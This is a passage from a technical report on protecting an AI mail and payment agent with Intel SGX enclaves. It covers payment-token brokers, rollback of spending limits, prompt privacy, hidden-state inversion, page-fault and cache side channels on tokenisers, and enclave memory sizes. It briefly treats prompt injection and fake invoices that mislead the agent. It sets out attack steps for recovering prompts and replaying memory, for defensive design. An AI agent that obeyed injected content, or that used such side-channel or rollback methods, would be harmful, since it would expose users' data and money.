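If the plumber's invoice is a fake with the thief's account number on it, it needs no hidden instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) lists false payment details as a separate kind of attack from prompt injection, so a filter that looks for instructions may find nothing wrong. An enclave without a policy would attach the token and pay. The list of approved accounts stops this payment, but it would not stop an inflated bill of €199 from a plumber the user has already approved. The enclave can check the fields of a request, but it cannot check whether anyone repaired the boiler.

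The operator can misuse the token too. The agent runs outside the enclave, so the operator can change the account number in a request before it reaches the enclave, or copy whatever the agent uses to identify itself and send new requests in its name. Forough and colleagues define tool-call integrity as requiring both that the operator can't alter a call and that the system releases it only under the intended policy. A broker enclave meets only the second requirement. The operator can't extract the token from the enclave, but can use it to spend up to the user's limits.

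Ganesan tries to prevent such requests by accepting requests only from processes that the authenticator launched. But the operating system supplies that information, and Ganesan's threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights on the developer's machine. The check therefore doesn't help an SGX broker whose main adversary is the operator.

Approval on the user's own device works better. In Ganesan's design, the user's phone shows a summary of a risky action and signs a digest that covers exactly that action, so nobody can reuse the approval for another one. If the mail agent's broker demands such a signature for every new payee, the operator can't produce it, because the signing key never leaves the phone. The user still has to read what they approve, and Hartman worries that people who see many requests will start approving them without looking. Hartman suggests limiting the number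 of requests and occasionally inserting test requests. Hartman also forbids the broker from considering the agent's stated reason for a request, since a misled agent would write a convincing one.

These checks are still needed with better tokens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token tied to a private key proves that the sender holds the key, not that anyone authorised the task. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls just before they run. In its tests, a baseline that validated only the access token blocked none of six kinds of misuse, including calls to the wrong tool and reuse of an earlier permission.

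Protecting the payment token therefore depends as much on the policy as on the enclave, and the user has to choose the policy well. Matetic and colleagues leave that choice to the account's owner and suggest that experts review ready-made policies, because policies are hard to write correctly.

### Rolling back a spending limit

A weekly limit requires the broker to keep a record of what it has spent. Suppose the enclave seals a file on Monday that records €0 spent, and another on Thursday that records €480. The operator stops the enclave, puts Monday's file back and restarts it. Sealing does not let the enclave detect that the file is old, so the enclave allows another €500. An operator who uses up the limit and then restores Monday's file nine times, spending the full €500 after each restart, can spend €5,000. Restoring an old file can also bring back an account the user has removed from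 the approved list, or a higher limit the user has lowered.

The standard defence is a monotonic counter, a number that hardware can increase but never decrease. If the counter stands at 41 before a payment, the enclave raises it to 42, seals the new total together with the number 42, and only then sends the money. After a restart, the enclave rejects any file whose number is lower than the counter. However, if the server crashes after the counter is raised but before the new file is stored, the latest file still contains 41, and the enclave rejects it even though nobody has cheated. The user's device then has to set up the broker again.

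SGX servers have no such counter. Intel used to provide one through an additional enclave, but that enclave does not exist on server hardware. Intel's support staff wrote on the company's forum that the counters relied on a management engine that Intel builds into client machines but not into servers. Intel removed the feature from its Linux development kit starting with version 2.9. Its documentation from August 2021 still lists the counters for Windows 10, while the support staff wrote that no platform had them any more. Both sources indicate that the counters are unavailable on Linux servers.

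The enclave can get the same protection from a counter elsewhere. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* mentions cloud providers that use the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip, for counters. But the enclave can reach the TPM only through untrusted software, and Intel's support staff wrote that SGX never had a secure path to one. Unless the enclave can authenticate the chip's responses, the operator can give the enclave an old counter value. A counter on a machine that the operator doesn't control, such as the employer's key server, avoids this but adds a message to each payment. A weekly limit also needs a trustworthy clock, and the enclave can get the time over an encrypted connection to a time server.

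The payment service could keep the count instead. In Ganesan's design, every signed request carries a number that must be higher than the last, and the service revokes the credential if it isn't. This also exposes an operator who runs two copies of the same broker, but it only works with services that adopt the scheme. A spending limit on the token is simpler, if the payment service lets customers set one, because nothing the operator does to the enclave can change it.

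A broker can also avoid saving anything. AEGIS keeps no state between requests, so there is nothing to roll back. In one version of DelegaTEE, any restart ends access until the owner sends the password again. For the mail agent, the user's device would have to send the remaining budget along with the token, because sending the full €500 after every restart would have the same effect as a rollback. The device could calculate the remaining budget from the payment service's records. After a restart, the agent could not make payments until the device was online. DelegaTEE's other version runs on a central server, which makes it more like a cloud broker, and it does save sealed files. For that version, Matetic and colleagues assume that no attacker controls the server's software, and they refer to other work for rollback protection.

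### What comes back in the reply

A payment service's reply can contain secrets as well. Websites recognise a logged-in user by a session cookie, a string that works much like a temporary password, and anyone who copies it can take over the session. DelegaTEE encrypts these cookies before it passes a page on. A service may also send a new access token to replace one about to expire, and the enclave has to keep the new token. The safest rule is to return only the fields the agent needs. DelegaTEE's PayPal enclave, for example, returns only a confirmation number.

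The broker also needs to limit where it sends the token, because some websites send back a copy of every request they receive. If a misled agent could make the broker call one of these sites, the reply would contain the token. Kenney and colleagues tried three such sites, and none received the credential, because their vault attaches it only to requests for the service it belongs to. Even with an encrypted connection and a minimal reply, the operator can see when the enclave contacts the payment service and roughly how much data they exchange.

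Other credentials give access to data that the agent needs in full. If the broker also held the token for the user's inbox, the operator could not copy the token, but could read the mail in the agent's memory once the enclave passed it to the agent. The mail may include password-reset links and one-time login codes, which would let the operator into other accounts. DelegaTEE's mail policy can hold back messages by sender, date, subject or content, so a broker could withhold those that contain login codes. It would still have to release the plumber's invoice, because the agent has to put the invoice's text into a prompt for the model.

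## Putting prompt handling and the embedding layer in an enclave

Forough and colleagues recommend SGX for prompt handling and the embedding layer as well as for credentials. Unlike a payment token, a prompt has to reach the model, so how well SGX protects it depends on what the enclave passes to the GPU and what the operator can learn by observing the enclave while it runs.

### From text to vectors

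Most current language models split text by byte-pair encoding. The tokeniser cuts the prompt into words and each word into single characters. It then joins neighbouring pieces using a ranked list of merge rules, always applying the highest-ranked rule that fits, until none does. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "BPE" as an example. Rule 426 joins the space before the word to "B", and rule 1,687 joins "P" to "E", leaving two tokens. The embedding layer then uses each token's number to pick a row from its table.

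The embedding layer fits premise 2 well in both size and position. In Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B, the embedding table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each. At two bytes per number, it takes up 262 MB and holds about 1.9% of the model's parameters. The table in Llama 3 8B has 128,256 rows of the same width and takes up about 1.05 GB. Both tables fit into the protected memory of a current SGX server. The embedding lookup is also the model's first step, so a developer can split the model there without changing any later layer.

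The embedding layer's output can still reveal the prompt. If the enclave looks up "invoice" and sends the row to an unprotected GPU, the operator can download the same embedding table, find the row with the same 4,096 numbers, and read off the token. With an index of the rows, this is nearly instant.

Keeping the embedding table secret would help only a little. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model's output layer typically shares its weights with the table, in which case the GPU has to hold a copy. Even without a copy, the operator would see the same vector whenever the same token appeared, and could guess common words from their frequency, as with a simple substitution cipher. The enclave therefore has to change the vectors it sends in order to protect the prompt.

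### Replacing words before they leave the enclave

*Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CMIF, a system that runs the embedding layer under Occlum in an enclave on an SGX2 processor and the other layers on a remote server with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Many earlier systems used masked offloading, in which data must return to the enclave at every nonlinear step of the model. CMIF instead replaces some of the user's words with similar ones and never undoes the change, so the server can run all its layers in one pass.

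The replacement works as follows:

1. For each word in the vocabulary, CMIF lists the 30 other words whose embedding vectors point in the most similar directions. It can do this in advance.
2. It rescales the similarities so that the closest word on the list scores 1 and the most distant scores 0.
3. When the user's text arrives, it adds separate random noise to each score and picks the word with the highest total.

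This rule is known as Report-Noisy-Max. It comes from differential privacy, a mathematical approach to limiting how much an output reveals about an input. If *S*(*x*) is the list for word *x* and *u* is the score, the replacement is

*M*(*x*) = arg max over *y* in *S*(*x*) of [*u*(*x*, *y*) + Lap(Δ/ε)]

Here Lap(Δ/ε) is a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε, and Δ is the most a score can differ between two inputs, which is 1 after rescaling. The user chooses ε, the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more noise. At ε = 1 the noise is about as large as the range of scores, so a distant candidate is often selected.

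Yu and colleagues treat a token as sensitive if its frequency is in the bottom 20%. CMIF always replaces sensitive tokens, and replaces any other token with probability *p*, normally 0.3.

CMIF took 0.72 seconds (28.78%) longer for Llama 2 7B and 0.74 seconds (38.12%) longer for Llama 3 8B than the same split between two machines without an enclave or any replacement. The paper attributes most of this added time to SGX's memory encryption and less than 1% to the replacement step.

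The loss of accuracy depends on the model and the task. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, scored 0.905 on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With CMIF, its accuracy fell to 0.827 at ε = 1 and 0.845 at ε = 3, so it made roughly 60% to 80% more errors. The best competing replacement method reached 0.768. Llama 3 8B lost 0.15% with CMIF on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

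The client in these tests was a Xeon server with 499 GB of memory. Most users could not run CMIF's enclave on their own device, because Intel no longer builds SGX into new laptops. They would also have less reason to, since the operator already cannot read text on the user's own machine. An enclave there would mainly hide the model owner's table from the user. The enclave does matter on the mail agent's rented server, where the operator could otherwise read the text before CMIF changed it.

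### What the noise guarantees

Yu and colleagues state CMIF's guarantee for one token at a time. For any two sensitive words, the chance of getting a given replacement from one is at most e^ε times the chance of getting it from the other, or 2.7 times at ε = 1. If one of the words is common, the bound rises to e^(ε + ln(1/*p*)), or about 9.1 with the normal setting.

These factors multiply over a text. If two emails differ in 20 sensitive words, the bound at ε = 1 is e^20, or about 485 million. The real leak may be much smaller, but a guarantee this loose does not rule out the server telling the two emails apart with near certainty.

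The bound also assumes that both words can produce the same replacement, but CMIF gives each word its own list. Suppose "electrician" is on the list for "plumber" but not on the list for "oncologist". A server that receives "electrician" can then rule out "oncologist", whatever the value of ε. And because CMIF chooses replacements with similar meanings, the server can usually infer what the email is about.

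Agents make the problem worse because they usually resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. If the enclave draws new noise each time, the server can compare the versions. A common word comes through unchanged at least 70% of the time, so a few versions are enough to identify it. A developer can prevent this by having the enclave store the noise it draws and reuse it.

An agent also needs some words to be exact. Suppose the plumber's account number takes up ten common tokens. The chance that CMIF leaves all ten unchanged is 0.7^10, or less than 3%. If it changes even one, the model receives the wrong account number. CMIF's tests covered classification, summaries and instruction following, where approximate wording is often good enough.

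Even perfect noise in the prompt would not protect the reply, because the server runs the output layer and can read what it produces. If the model answers with a tool call to pay the plumber €180, the operator learns the amount and the payee.

For exact values, a simpler method should work better. The enclave can replace the account number with a label such as "ACCOUNT-1" before it sends the prompt, and put the number back when the tool call returns. The model can arrange the payment without the digits, so the account number is separable, like the payment token. But the model needs the meaning of the plumber's description of the fault to summarise it or plan the next visit, and a label would remove that meaning. Premise 2 therefore holds for some values in a prompt but not for its meaning.

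### Recovering text from hidden states

A developer could also put more of the model in the enclave and send hidden states from a later layer. These vectors might seem safe to send because each one depends on all the text before it, so no public table lists them.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they still identify the text. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Let *r*(*s*; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt *s*, in a standard decoder-only model with weights θ. If the weights start out random and the model is then trained by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one

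*s* ≠ *s*′ implies *r*(*s*; θ) ≠ *r*(*s*′; θ)

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is very smooth (real-analytic), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of falling in. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They then showed that training does not move the weights into the zero-probability set. They also compared about five billion pairs from 100,000 real prompts and found no two prompts with the same hidden state. Rounding the weights to four or eight bits, which the proof does not cover, produced no matches either.

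The SIPIT algorithm recovers the prompt from hidden states one token at a time. The hidden state at each position depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until the computed state matches the observed one, then moves on to the second. It uses gradients to try the most promising candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

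SIPIT needs the hidden states at every position and the weights of the layers that produced them. An operator whose GPU runs the remaining layers has the states, because attention uses all positions, and also has the weights if the model is published. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem for last-layer states. Since injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, the paper treats the remaining difficulty as how to compute it efficiently.

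Enough noise can defeat SIPIT, which is certain to succeed only while the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens. An enclave could add more noise than that, but the model would then have to run on the distorted states. Against CMIF, SIPIT would recover the altered words exactly but not the originals, so CMIF's protection comes entirely from replacing the words.

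### What the operating system sees of a lookup

Even if the GPU is also protected and vectors leave the enclave only in encrypted form, the operator may learn the prompt by observing which memory locations the enclave reads. Yu and colleagues exclude side channels like this access-pattern leak from CMIF's threat model. Forough and colleagues count resistance to them as a separate security goal.

The operating system manages an enclave's memory, so it controls the page tables, which record where each 4 KB page is and whether a program may access it. Vanoverloop, Sánchez and colleagues, in *TLBlur*, explain how an attacker can use this control against an enclave in what they call a controlled-channel attack. Against an embedding table, it would work like this:

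1. The operating system withdraws access to all the table's pages.
2. The enclave tries to read a row. The processor raises a page fault, leaves the enclave and tells the operating system which page caused it.
3. The operating system notes the page, restores access to it and resumes the enclave.
4. When the enclave touches a different page, the operating system withdraws access to the previous one, so that it will notice the next visit too.

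The result is an ordered list of pages with no measurement noise. Researchers have used such lists to reconstruct text, images and complete cryptographic keys from enclaves.

Embedding tables are especially exposed because their rows are wide. Each row in Llama 3 8B's table takes up 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, exactly two 4 KB pages. If the table starts at a page boundary, token number *t* occupies pages 2*t* and 2*t* + 1, so a fault on page 6,000 of the table reveals token 3,000. If the table starts elsewhere, each row touches three pages, but the middle one still identifies the token because no other row uses it. The operator can then look up the token number in the public vocabulary. The developer can't fit more rows on each page by using larger pages, because SGX supports only 4 KB pages for enclaves.

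Smaller models have narrower rows, such as the 768 numbers per row in GPT-2 Small. At two bytes per number, a page holds between two and three of these rows. To tell them apart, the operator can add a cache attack, which distinguishes blocks of 64 bytes. Umar and colleagues carried one out against a real SGX enclave on a 3rd-generation Xeon. A program on another core filled parts of the shared cache with its own data, let the enclave do its lookup, and then timed how long its data took to read. The data that had become slower to read revealed which row the enclave had looked up. Their table had only 256 rows of 64 numbers, and they averaged ten measurements for each point, so the test proves that the leak exists but not that an attacker could read a long prompt this way.

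The tokeniser also leaks, because it looks up pieces of the prompt in tables. Umar and colleagues assume that it runs on the user's own trusted device, but the mail agent has to process invoices while the user's phone is off. In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered prompts from a tokeniser inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. The vocabulary of Llama 3.2 was spread over 2,175 pages, about 59 tokens to a page, so page tracking alone could not identify individual tokens and they combined it with a cache attack. Finding where each token was stored took about six hours. After that, they needed to observe each prompt only once.

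The recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. When the prompts were invented customer profiles, the attack revealed complete credit card details in 79.2% and 93.6% of cases respectively. Hornetz and colleagues had to find ways around TDX's restrictions, which prevent the host from accessing the page tables. With SGX the host manages those tables, so the same tokeniser in an enclave should be at least as exposed to page tracking.

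Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security notice about the attack, states that software inside the trusted environment can mitigate it by following Intel's guidance on side channels. The mail agent's developer would have to apply that guidance to every routine whose memory accesses depend on the text, including the search through old mail and the code that opens attachments.

### Hiding the lookups

AEX-Notify, a feature of current SGX servers, lets an enclave run its own code when it resumes after an interruption. Intel's development kit uses it to stop attackers from running an enclave one instruction at a time, but they can still see the sequence of page faults. TLBlur, a defence built by Vanoverloop and colleagues, uses AEX-Notify to hide which pages the enclave recently used. Before the enclave continues, TLBlur reloads the addresses of those pages into a small cache in the processor, and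 the operating system cannot see accesses served from that cache.

This suits programs that keep returning to the same few pages. The cache in a 4th-generation Xeon holds a little over 2,000 page addresses, enough for about 1,000 of Llama 3 8B's 128,256 embedding rows. The operating system could still detect the first access to each row, and most words in an email appear only a few times.

An embedding table therefore needs oblivious lookup, in which the memory accesses do not depend on the token. Umar and colleagues measured three methods inside an SGX enclave. The simplest reads the whole table for every token and keeps only the row needed. Circuit ORAM, a form of oblivious RAM, stores the rows in a tree and moves each row to a new random place after every use, so repeated lookups of the same row look unrelated. Deep hash embedding replaces the table with a small neural network that computes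 the vector from a list of hashes of the token number. It uses the same memory accesses for every token.

The model was GPT-2 medium, which has 50,257 rows of 1,024 numbers and ran entirely on the CPU.

| Method | Processing a 256-token prompt | Each new token | Memory added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup (leaks) | 183.7 ms | 37.2 ms | None |
| Reading the whole table | 534.7 ms | 57.1 ms | None |
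| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 ms | 38.6 ms | 513.6 MB |
| Deep hash embedding | 190.0 ms | 38.9 ms | 56.0 MB |

Deep hash embedding adds almost no time, but it changes the model. Umar and colleagues had to retrain all of GPT-2 medium's layers, not just the first, and the model still predicted text slightly less well than with its table. Circuit ORAM works with an unchanged model and adds 67 milliseconds. That is about a third of the original time here, but the share would be larger if a fast GPU ran the later layers. Reading the whole table slows down the most as tables grow. Llama 3 8B's table is about five times as large as GPT-2 medium's, so if the time grows in proportion, a 1,000-token prompt would take about seven seconds longer.

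A GPU trusted environment avoids this overhead. The host cannot observe accesses to the GPU's own memory, so the developer can leave the embedding table there with the rest of the model. This considerably weakens the case for an SGX embedding layer, because a protected GPU can do the lookup itself and an unprotected one would expose vectors that reveal the prompt. The main exception is masked offloading, where the enclave needs the vectors to mask them.

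The tokeniser is harder to move. Lee and colleagues found that it ran 632 times slower on a GPU, because each merge depends on the one before. On the CPU, protecting it with Circuit ORAM made it 19.3 times slower and tripled the average wait for the model's first token. Hornetz and colleagues had been more optimistic about a similar defence. In their tests, a protected lookup took between 52 and 369 times as long as an ordinary one, but still only microseconds. However, they timed only the step that converts a finished token to its number, and the full tokeniser for Llama 3.1 8B makes about 15 lookups per token. Lee and colleagues' figures are therefore a better guide to the delay a user would notice.

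Because a tokeniser's tables never change, their own system, OTRO, can keep several copies of them, each in a different secret order. After a fixed number of lookups in one copy, OTRO switches to another and reshuffles the first in the background. It also tokenises the next part of a prompt while the GPU works on the previous part. Lee and colleagues tested OTRO in a TDX virtual machine with an H100 GPU. With three of the four models they tried, prompts of 100,000 words took no longer than without protection. At 2,000 words, the wait for the first token roughly doubled, to about a quarter of a second. Most of the mail agent's prompts would be closer to the shorter length.

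OTRO does not hide a prompt's length. Lee and colleagues calculated what an operator could learn from length alone if it had a list of 20,000 chatbot prompts that included the user's. On average, the length narrows the list to the equivalent of about 46 prompts, or about two for prompts over 500 bytes. The operator would rarely have such a list for private letters, but might for standard invoices or form emails. Padding prompts to a few fixed lengths reduces this leak.

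The copies also take up memory, all of which has to be protected memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, OTRO needs 29 copies, which add about 1.6 GB, more than the model's whole embedding table.

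## How much protected memory an agent needs and how much SGX provides

The 1.6 GB that OTRO adds for a single tokeniser is about 17 times the protected memory that an early SGX processor offered to programs, but about 0.3% of what Intel's largest current server processors offer. Premise 3, that enclave memory is scarce, was true of the early processors. Whether it is still a reason not to put a whole agent in an enclave depends on the processor and on what the agent has to keep in memory.

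### When the enclave page cache is full

The machine's firmware sets aside the enclave page cache (EPC) at startup, and all the enclaves on the machine share it. If they need more than it holds, the operating system moves some of their pages to ordinary memory. Since it cannot read them, it uses two special instructions, which Intel calls EWB and ELDU, and the processor does the rest:

1. The operating system chooses some pages and marks them as blocked, which stops the processor from setting up any new access to them.
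2. It interrupts every core that is running the enclave. This forces the cores out of the enclave and makes them discard the page addresses they had stored.
3. It issues EWB for each page. The processor encrypts the page, adds an authentication code and a fresh version number, and writes the result to ordinary memory. The version number stays in the EPC, in a special page that has room for 512 of them.
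4. When the enclave next needs the page, the processor raises a page fault and leaves the enclave. The operating system issues ELDU, and the processor decrypts the page and checks the code and the version number. If the operating system has altered the page or supplied an older copy, the check fails and the page does not load.

Paging keeps the enclave's data safe, but it is slow. *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (2022) reports that evicting one page takes an average of 12,000 processor cycles, or about 4 microseconds at 3 GHz. In an experiment in *Secure Content-Based Routing Using Intel Software Guard Extensions* (2017), a program stored subscriptions for a message-routing service, once inside an enclave and once outside. Paging began when the program used just over 90 MB of memory. At 213 MB, adding a subscription took 18 times as long inside the enclave as outside.

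A language model would do much worse, because a standard model uses all of its weights for every token it generates. At two bytes per weight, Llama 2 7B takes up about 14 GB, or 3.4 million pages. On an early SGX processor, almost every page would have to be evicted from the EPC and loaded back for each new token. At 12,000 cycles per page, the evictions alone would take one 3 GHz core about 14 seconds per token, so a 100-token reply would take more than 20 minutes.

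### From 128 MB to 512 GB

Most early SGX processors reserved about 128 MB of protected memory, of which programs could use about 94 MB, according to *TEEMon* (2020). SGX's own records took up the rest. Intel gives 256 MB as the maximum for Xeons before the 3rd generation of its Scalable line. Even that was too little for most serious server software. *DuckDB-SGX2* (2024) describes most database prototypes built for the first version of SGX as impractical because they were either too slow or too weakly protected.

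The 3rd generation, which Intel launched in 2021, raised the maximum to 512 GB per processor socket, so a two-socket server can have 1 TB. According to an Intel support page last reviewed in June 2026, these are still the maximums for Xeon 6, and some Xeon 6+ models also support EPCs of about 1 TB. An enclave can span at most two sockets, so 1 TB is also the most that one enclave can have without paging.

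Some recent processors offer less. Some 4th-generation Xeons are limited to 128 GB and some 5th-generation ones to 64 GB. Intel's list of SGX processors gives 64 GB for the Xeon D line, which Intel makes for compact network and industrial machines, and only 0.5 GB for the 2021 models of the entry-level Xeon E.

A customer who rents a server may get less EPC than the processor supports, because the cloud provider decides how much of the machine's ordinary memory to reserve for it. If the machine runs several virtual machines, the provider also decides how much each one gets. *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that Linux cannot take back EPC pages it has allocated to a virtual machine, so the provider has to plan these shares in advance.

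Some recent papers still describe SGX as it was before 2021. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) contrasts early enclaves, limited by the EPC, with recent confidential virtual machines, which have more protected memory. That difference reflects the age of the hardware as much as the design, since a current Xeon with both SGX and TDX can give hundreds of gigabytes to either. *SecureInfer* (2025) describes a system that splits a language model between SGX and a GPU, and moves data into the enclave in small chunks to avoid paging. The small chunks make more sense in this system because it is meant for small machines outside data centres.

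### What Intel gave up to enlarge the EPC

Intel could not simply reserve more memory, because of how early SGX protected it. Encryption hides the contents of memory, but someone with access to the memory chips could still change the encrypted data, or record it and put it back later (a replay attack). The early processors detected both attacks with an integrity tree. Counters recorded the version of each piece of enclave memory, further counters protected those, and the top counters stayed inside the processor, where an attacker could not reach them.

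Each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can protect by eight, according to Intel's own account of the change, *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021). Going from 128 MB to 512 GB, a factor of 4,096 (8⁴), would therefore take four more levels. The tree takes up memory, and the processor has to fetch parts of it to check a read, so programs that used a lot of enclave memory were already slow.

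Developers wanted more memory because they had started to run whole applications in enclaves. Johnson and colleagues cite the library operating systems Haven and Graphene as the work that challenged the assumption that enclaves would stay small. Intel responded by removing the integrity tree. Current servers encrypt enclave memory with AES-XTS, a standard method for encrypting stored data, and this adds only a small delay to each access.

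The tree had also stopped some attacks by software, so Intel had to replace that protection. A hostile operating system might, for example, set up a second address for the same physical memory to get around the processor's access checks. The processor now keeps an extra bit with each 64-byte line of memory to record whether an enclave wrote it. If ordinary software reads an enclave's line, it gets a fixed value instead of the encrypted data. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. Firmware also checks at startup that no two addresses inside the EPC lead to the same memory.

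These measures do not stop a physical attacker. The table compares the protection in early processors, based on Johnson and colleagues, with the protection in current servers, based on Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2026).

| Attack on enclave memory | Early SGX protects against it | Current servers protect against it |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads, alters or replays the contents | Yes | Yes |
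| A physical attacker reads the contents | Yes | Partly |
| A physical attacker alters the contents | Yes | No, or partly with an optional integrity mode |
| A physical attacker replays old contents | Yes | No |

Intel's support page on EPC sizes still describes the larger EPC as integrity-protected. This is true against software attacks, but not against someone who can attach a device to the memory bus, the wires between the processor and the memory modules.

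If the mail agent's payment broker keeps its weekly spending total in enclave memory, such a device can copy the encrypted line holding that total on Monday and write it back on Thursday. The line decrypts correctly, so the enclave continues from Monday's lower total. This has the same effect as rolling back a sealed file, but the attacker does not have to restart the enclave. An early SGX processor would have detected the old line.

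The optional integrity mode, which only some processors have, stores a short authentication code with each line. It would not stop this attack, because the attacker can put back the old code along with the old line.

AES-XTS only partly protects memory from being read, because under the same key it always encrypts the same 16 bytes at the same address to the same result. An attacker who removes the memory modules and reads them once learns little, but one who watches the bus for weeks can see when a value returns to an earlier one. If a block always contains either "approved" or "refused", the attacker sees only two encrypted versions and can work out which is which from what the agent does next. A long random access token is much harder to identify this way. Intel suggests that developers mix fresh random data into sensitive values each time they write them, which uses more memory.

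The change helps an attacker who can open the machine, such as an employee with access to the server room, but not an operator who controls only the host's software. Intel has credited Jethro Beekman and Raoul Strackx of Fortanix with describing a potential attack that uses a replay device of this kind.

The payment token needs only a few kilobytes, so it would have fit in the older, smaller EPC, which had stronger physical protection. A developer who uses SGX on a current server to protect small secrets therefore gets weaker physical protection and extra memory the enclave does not use. Switching to a confidential virtual machine with TDX would not restore the older protection, because Intel's table of memory protections covers SGX and TDX together.

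### A memory budget for the mail agent

The model's weights and its KV cache take up the most memory. The weights usually take two bytes per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB for its weights and one with 70 billion needs about 140 GB.

The KV cache grows with the conversation. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value for every token. Each key and each value consists of 8 × 128 numbers of two bytes. One token therefore takes up

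32 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

The 3.1 version of the model accepts up to 131,072 tokens. At that length the cache takes 16 GiB, slightly more than the weights. The mail agent would rarely need that much. A prompt of 10,000 tokens, enough for a long exchange of emails, takes about 1.3 GB.

| Item | Size | Compared with 94 MB (early SGX) | Share of 512 GB (large current Xeon) |
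|---|---|---|---|
| Payment token and spending policy | A few kilobytes | Fits easily | Almost nothing |
| Llama 3 8B, embedding table | 1.05 GB | 11 times as large | 0.2% |
| KV cache for 10,000 tokens | 1.3 GB | 14 times as large | 0.3% |
| Weights of a 7B model | 14 GB | 150 times as large | 3% |
| KV cache for 131,072 tokens | 16 GiB | 180 times as large | 3% |
| Weights of a 70B model | 140 GB | 1,500 times as large | 27% |

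Of the items in the table, only the credentials fit in protected memory on early hardware. Forough and colleagues' advice to put only small parts of an agent in SGX suits that hardware well. Every item fits on one socket of a large current Xeon. Llama 3.1 8B with a full cache needs about 33 GB and would fit even in the 64 GB EPC of a Xeon D. A 512 GB EPC could hold one copy of the model and about 30 full-length conversations.

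If the mail agent calls a hosted model instead, its enclave holds a Python interpreter, some libraries, and the mail the agent is working on, but no weights or KV cache. Even if these contents took 2 GB (an assumed figure), they would fill less than half a percent of the largest EPC. A current server therefore has enough protected memory to run the whole program in an enclave.

Capacity still limits the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2 TB at two bytes per parameter, twice the maximum for one enclave. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the EPC of a two-socket server and leave no room for a KV cache. On processors with a smaller EPC, much smaller models exceed the limit. A 70B model at two bytes per parameter does not fit in 128 GB, but it fits if the developer compresses the weights to one byte each, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

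### Whole models inside an enclave

A model that fits in the EPC is still of little use if memory encryption makes it too slow. Chrapek and colleagues tested the speed of Llama 2 models on servers with two 5th-generation Xeons. For SGX, they used Gramine 1.7 on a machine without virtualisation and gave the enclave the largest EPC they could, to minimise paging. The models ran in PyTorch with Intel's extension, which uses the processors' built-in matrix-multiplication circuits. In the main comparison, the models processed 1,024 input tokens and generated 128.

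On one socket, SGX added 4.80% to 6.15% overhead compared with running the model on the same machine without protection, and TDX added 5.51% to 10.68%. In every case, the model produced text considerably faster than the average human reading speed of 200 milliseconds per word.

SGX had less overhead than TDX in these tests mainly because it did not need a virtual machine. An unprotected virtual machine already had an overhead of 1.82% to 5.38%, and TDX added another 3.02% to 7.01%. The overhead from the protection itself was about the same for both technologies. The mail agent's developer would probably rent SGX as part of a virtual machine, as Azure's customers do, and would then have the virtualisation overhead with either technology. SGX's advantage could therefore shrink or disappear in the cloud.

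Intel supported this study and supplied hardware for it, and the results are good for Intel's products. But Chrapek and colleagues published their code and settings so others can repeat the tests, and they reported serious problems with both technologies.

### Memory on two sockets

The worst of these problems appeared when a model used both sockets. In a two-socket server, each processor has its own memory modules. It can also use the other processor's memory, but more slowly, because the data must cross a link between the two. This arrangement is called non-uniform memory access (NUMA), and each group of cores with its nearby memory is called a node. A well-tuned program keeps each core's data on that core's own node.

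With two sockets, the overhead of TDX rose to between 12.11% and 23.81%. The overhead of SGX rose to as much as 230%, so the same work could take more than three times as long. Chrapek and colleagues report only this maximum for SGX and do not plot the individual results, so it is less informative than the figures for one socket.

Part of the slowdown comes from encrypting data on the link between the processors. Johnson and colleagues explain that the processors encrypt enclave data that crosses this link and protect it against changes and replays, so the link has the replay protection that the memory itself has lost. Chrapek and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to the way SGX presents all of the enclave's memory as a single node, which means the program cannot tell which memory is near which core. In the worst case, all of the model's data ends up on one socket, and half of the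 cores have to fetch everything over the encrypted link.

A similar problem can appear on a single socket. Some Xeons have a setting, meant to speed up machine learning, that divides one socket into several smaller nodes. With this setting on, the overhead in the tests rose from about 5% to 42%, because the drivers for SGX and TDX do not support these smaller nodes either. Turning the setting off avoids this, but on a rented machine the mail agent's developer would have to ask the provider to do it.

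*NUMA-Torch* (2026) describes memory placement as a bottleneck for language models on multi-socket servers even without an enclave, and notes that popular software such as llama.cpp is not designed around it. Its compiler divides each operation between the sockets, puts each part's data in the memory nearest its socket, and ties the work to that socket's cores. A program in an SGX enclave cannot do this while only one NUMA node is visible to it.

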